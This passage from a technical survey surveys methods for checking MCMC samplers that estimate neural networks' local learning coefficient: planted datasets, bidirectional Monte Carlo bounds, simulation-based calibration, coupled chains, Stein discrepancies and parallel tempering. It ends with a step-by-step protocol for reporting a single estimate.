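They also compared samplers on 72 planted datasets, allowing five and a half hours per run. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the fastest when it succeeded, taking about 130 seconds on average, compared with 3,200 for their own Gibbs sampler, which updates one group of variables at a time. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo succeeded about 20 percent less often.

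Real labels don't come from a known teacher, so the MNIST experiment could only show whether the error had levelled off. A planted problem can at least use the researcher's own architecture and inputs. It also works for the localized posterior, whose prior is a Gaussian around the trained weights w*. We draw the teacher from that Gaussian and use the teacher to generate labels. With squared error, tempering is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by β, so the label noise must have the resulting variance. For classification, we can generate labels for nβ examples and set β to 1.

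This test would expose the error in the earlier example, where 100 steep and 100 shallow directions give a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 100. Over 5,000 steps, a chain that starts at the minimum gives an estimate of about 51. A chain that starts at an exact draw already has a typical amount of excess loss in the shallow directions, so it gives about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.

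### Bounds and calibration from simulated data

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use an exact draw to bound a sampler's error. Their method applies to annealed importance sampling, which takes a draw from the prior and moves it through a series of distributions that gradually bring in the likelihood. The program multiplies density ratios along the way, and the product is an unbiased estimate of the posterior's normalizing constant. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so a forward run gives a lower bound on the log constant. A run in reverse, from an exact posterior draw, gives an upper bound. On average,

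upper bound − lower bound ≥ KL(posterior ‖ samples) + KL(samples ‖ posterior)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first term is large if the samples miss a region, and the second if they fall where the posterior has little probability.

On two small distributions with separated modes, the bound was 2.31 when the true value was 1.84, and 1.18 when it was 1.09. For real data, Grosse and colleagues simulate a similar dataset from the fitted model, bound the error on the simulated data, and check that forward runs behave similarly on both datasets. In their experiments on regression and matrix factorization, they also found a bug in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language.

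Applying this to a large network would take a lot of computation, because every density ratio needs the loss on the whole dataset. The method also requires reversible steps, which rules out SGLD. The bound holds only on average. If the sampler misses a region with 1 percent of the posterior, only about one exact draw in a hundred will land there and reveal the omission.

*Simulation-based calibration* repeats the planted experiment many times. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) presents it as a general test for any program that produces posterior samples. For each simulated dataset, the researcher runs the sampler and records the rank of the teacher's value of some quantity among the sampled values. If the sampler is exact and its draws are independent, every rank is equally likely. This follows because posteriors averaged over simulated datasets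 give back the prior, an identity explained in *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022).

Calibration can reveal step-size bias. At εa = 1, the variance of an uncorrected Langevin chain is a third too large, so the true value of a weight lands in the outer tenth of the sampled values only 5.8 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Detecting this for one weight would take about 200 simulated datasets, each with its own sampling run. If a network takes hours to sample, a researcher would have to test a smaller version.

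*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasizes that the choice of which quantity to rank matters. Suppose a faulty program ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. It passes if we rank individual weights, because the teacher's weights also came from the prior. Ranking the training loss reveals the fault, because the teacher fits its own data much better than random networks do.

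A network drawn from the prior may also generate data quite unlike the real data. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks calibration given the observed data, using teachers drawn from the fitted posterior. But if the sampler under test supplies these teachers and always stays in the same region, no teacher comes from the regions it misses, so it can still pass.

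### Exact coefficients for two parameters

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm for calculating the exact LLC when the loss is equivalent to a polynomial in two parameters. The algorithm plots a point (i, j) for every term w₁ⁱw₂ʲ and forms the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the LLC is 1/δ, though the polynomial sometimes needs a change of variables first. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the diagonal crosses the line from (2, 0) to (0, 4) at δ = 4/3, so the LLC is 3/4. Adding 1/2 for the quadratic direction and 1/4 for the quartic one gives the same answer.

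They compared SGLD with the exact values on small networks that square their activations and use the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer:

| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The error grows with degeneracy, so SGLD exaggerates, in relative terms, how much simpler the deeper networks are. But Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used fixed settings and short chains. In 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spreads to a standard deviation of only 0.32, while under the localizing penalty (γ = 1) it could spread to 1. With five layers, the loss rises as the 62nd power of the distance from the solution in most directions, so it constrains the weights very little. Longer runs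 would show how much of the shortfall came from the short chains.

Deep linear networks provide known answers for far larger models but lack this kind of degeneracy, so the two benchmarks test different things. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also suggest freezing all but two weights of a larger model. This would give exact values for two-dimensional slices of the model if the loss on those slices is equivalent to a polynomial.

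### Coupled chains

Success on a test problem does not guarantee success on the real posterior. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, estimate how close a chain is to its stationary distribution on the real problem. They run pairs of chains with the same rule and the same starting distribution, but one chain has a head start of L steps. The program links their random numbers so that they eventually land on exactly the same point and stay together. If τ is the leading chain's step number when they meet, then

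total variation distance at step t ≤ average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Once a pair has met, running L more steps makes no difference to it, so late meetings indicate that the distribution is still changing. Suppose L is 1,000 and we run 100 pairs. If 97 meet by step 6,000 and the other three meet in the next 1,000 steps, the estimated distance at step 5,000 is at most 0.03.

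Couplings do not require an assumed limit on the starting error, as Smola's anytime-valid bound does, but they need enough pairs to include the rare late meetings. Biswas and colleagues show this on a target with equal modes at −4 and 4, using chains that start near 10. With a head start of one step, all 1,000 pairs met quickly in the nearer mode, so the estimated bound was misleadingly low. With 5,000 pairs, some chains crossed to the other mode before meeting, and the estimated bound was very different. A head start of 18,000 steps gave consistent results with 1,000 pairs.

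It is hard to make two chains meet exactly in a large network. If the chains are a distance D apart and propose Gaussian moves with standard deviation σ in each weight, the best coupling makes their proposals coincide with probability 2Φ(−D/(2σ)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If each of a million weights differs by σ/100, then D = 10σ and the probability is about one in 1.7 million. Chains in different symmetric copies of a network would practically never meet, even if their predictions agreed. For SGLD, the bound would apply to the distribution the chain settles into, which includes step-size bias, rather than to the intended target.

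### Stein discrepancy

Stein discrepancies do refer to the intended target. Let s(w) be the gradient of its log density. If w follows the target, then for any smooth vector function g that does not grow too fast,

E[s(w) · g(w) + div g(w)] = 0

where div g is the sum of the derivatives of each component of g with respect to its own weight. A Stein discrepancy is the largest violation of this equation over a chosen class of functions. If a kernel defines the class, the program can calculate the discrepancy from the draws and their gradients.

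A single function already makes a cheap check. For the localized posterior, g(w) = w − w* gives

E[nβ(w − w*) · ∇L(w) + γ‖w − w*‖²] = number of weights

Each Gaussian direction should contribute 1. At εa = 1, step-size bias raises that contribution to 4/3, however well the chains agree. A direction that the chain has not yet explored contributes less than 1, so in the example with 200 directions, the total at step 1,000 is 101 instead of 200. But harmless flat directions also lower the total until the chain has settled along them, and contributions that are too high can cancel those that are too low.

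Stein discrepancies have a more serious weakness when modes are well separated. Multiplying the density of an isolated mode by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the gradient there does not change. *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) gives an example in which the draws cover only one of two modes. Even when that mode held just 0.1 percent of the target's probability, half the average squared difference between the gradients, which limits how large the Stein discrepancy can be, was 0.0000016.

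Adding noise to the draws and tempering the target to match made missing modes easier to detect but did not reliably identify the right proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that comparing higher derivatives doesn't remove the blindness to proportions either. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that this blindness is harmless for predictions when the modes are symmetric copies of a network.

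### Helping the chains explore

Exchange Monte Carlo, also called parallel tempering, tries to get chains into regions they would otherwise miss. It runs a ladder of chains at inverse temperatures from 0 up to the intended value. The chains at low β cross barriers easily because the loss hardly affects them. From time to time the program proposes to swap the states of neighbouring chains k and k + 1, where k + 1 has the higher β, and accepts with probability

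min(1, exp[n(βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)(L(wₖ₊₁) − L(wₖ))])

The swap rule always accepts a swap that gives the chain with higher β a lower loss, and it preserves the target distribution at every temperature. In the localized posterior, γ can be the same at every temperature, so even the chain at β = 0 samples from a Gaussian around w*.

Nagata and Watanabe (2008) argue in *Exchange Monte Carlo Sampling From Bayesian Posterior for Singular Learning Machines* that exchange Monte Carlo helps more with singular models, such as neural networks, than with regular ones. They support this by comparing numerical estimates of the stochastic complexity (minus the log of the normalizing constant) with theoretical values.

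If the rescaled loss follows its ideal gamma distribution, parallel tempering can use far fewer chains for a degenerate model than for a regular one. A regular model with 200 weights has an LLC of 100. If β doubles from one chain to the next, swaps succeed about once in 800,000 attempts for this model, but 13 percent of the time for a degenerate model with an LLC of 10. Large networks still need many chains. Covering a thousandfold range of β with a 30 percent swap success rate takes about 50 chains for an LLC of 100 and about 470 for an LLC of 10,000. Each swap also requires the loss on the whole dataset.

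Each rung may also need its own step size. *Algebraic Geometrical Analysis of Metropolis Algorithm When Parameters Are Non-identifiable* (Nagata and Mototake, 2024) derives the acceptance rate for large Metropolis steps. By its formula, increasing n a hundredfold at a fixed step size reduces acceptance tenfold for the loss w² but only about threefold for w⁴. The well-known advice to aim for an acceptance rate of 0.234 comes from theory for regular models.

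A simpler option for predictions is to start the chains from independently trained networks, as Arnstad and colleagues did. But several runs of the same optimizer may all find similar solutions, so the training procedure is worth varying too. For the LLC at w*, the chains can start from small random displacements of w*. Other trained networks are unsuitable starting points because they are different solutions.

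### A protocol for reporting one estimate

Suppose a researcher has the LLC estimate of 51 from the example with 100 steep and 100 shallow directions, and doesn't know that the correct value is 100. R-hat and ESS for the rescaled excess loss itself meet the usual thresholds, and the standard error is 0.2. The researcher should report these numbers but also run further checks.

The researcher can next try longer runs. The estimate is 61 with 50,000 steps and 90 with 500,000, so the first estimate was far from converged. If runs that long take too much compute, starting chains from different points can reveal the problem sooner. The researcher adds random noise of equal strength to every weight in w* and starts new chains there. The excess loss disappears within a few hundred steps in the steep directions but persists in the shallow ones. If the noise has four times the target's variance in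 the shallow directions, the new chains average about 246 over 5,000 steps. The original chains approach the correct value from below, and the new ones approach it from above. Noise that is too strong could push a chain into another solution, so the researcher should also check that the network's predictions stay close to the original ones.

In the step-size sweep, the researcher halves the step size and doubles the number of steps, so the chains explore equally far. For small steps, the errors from finite steps and batch noise are both roughly proportional to the step size, so halving it should halve them. Here, ignoring batch noise, the estimate falls by only about 0.6, which rules out step size as the main problem.

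The second sampler should be prone to different errors than the first. MALA with full-dataset gradients removes the step-size and batch biases but is just as slow in the shallow directions, where an adaptive sampler may move faster. Finally, the researcher tests the original settings on a problem with a known answer, such as a planted version of the same network or a deep linear network of similar size.

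| Step | Errors it addresses | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat, ESS and standard error for the estimate itself | Sampling variance | Errors shared by all the chains |
| Runs 10 and 100 times as long | Sampling variance; dependence on the start | Still slower directions; regions behind barriers |
| Displaced starts | Dependence on the start; some missed regions | Regions that no start leads to |
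| Step-size sweep | Step-size and batch-gradient bias | Slow exploration |
| Second sampler | Step-size and batch-gradient bias; sometimes slow exploration | Mistakes that both samplers share |
| Test problem with a known answer | Any error that also occurs there, including a wrong β in the code | Whether the real network is degenerate in the same way |

After these checks, the researcher in the example should report the estimates from both sets of starts and from each run length, together with β, γ and the reference loss, instead of reporting 51 with a standard error of 0.2. Repeating the estimate at several values of γ would show how much it depends on γ, but no sampling check can establish that the localized posterior is the right distribution for the researcher's question.
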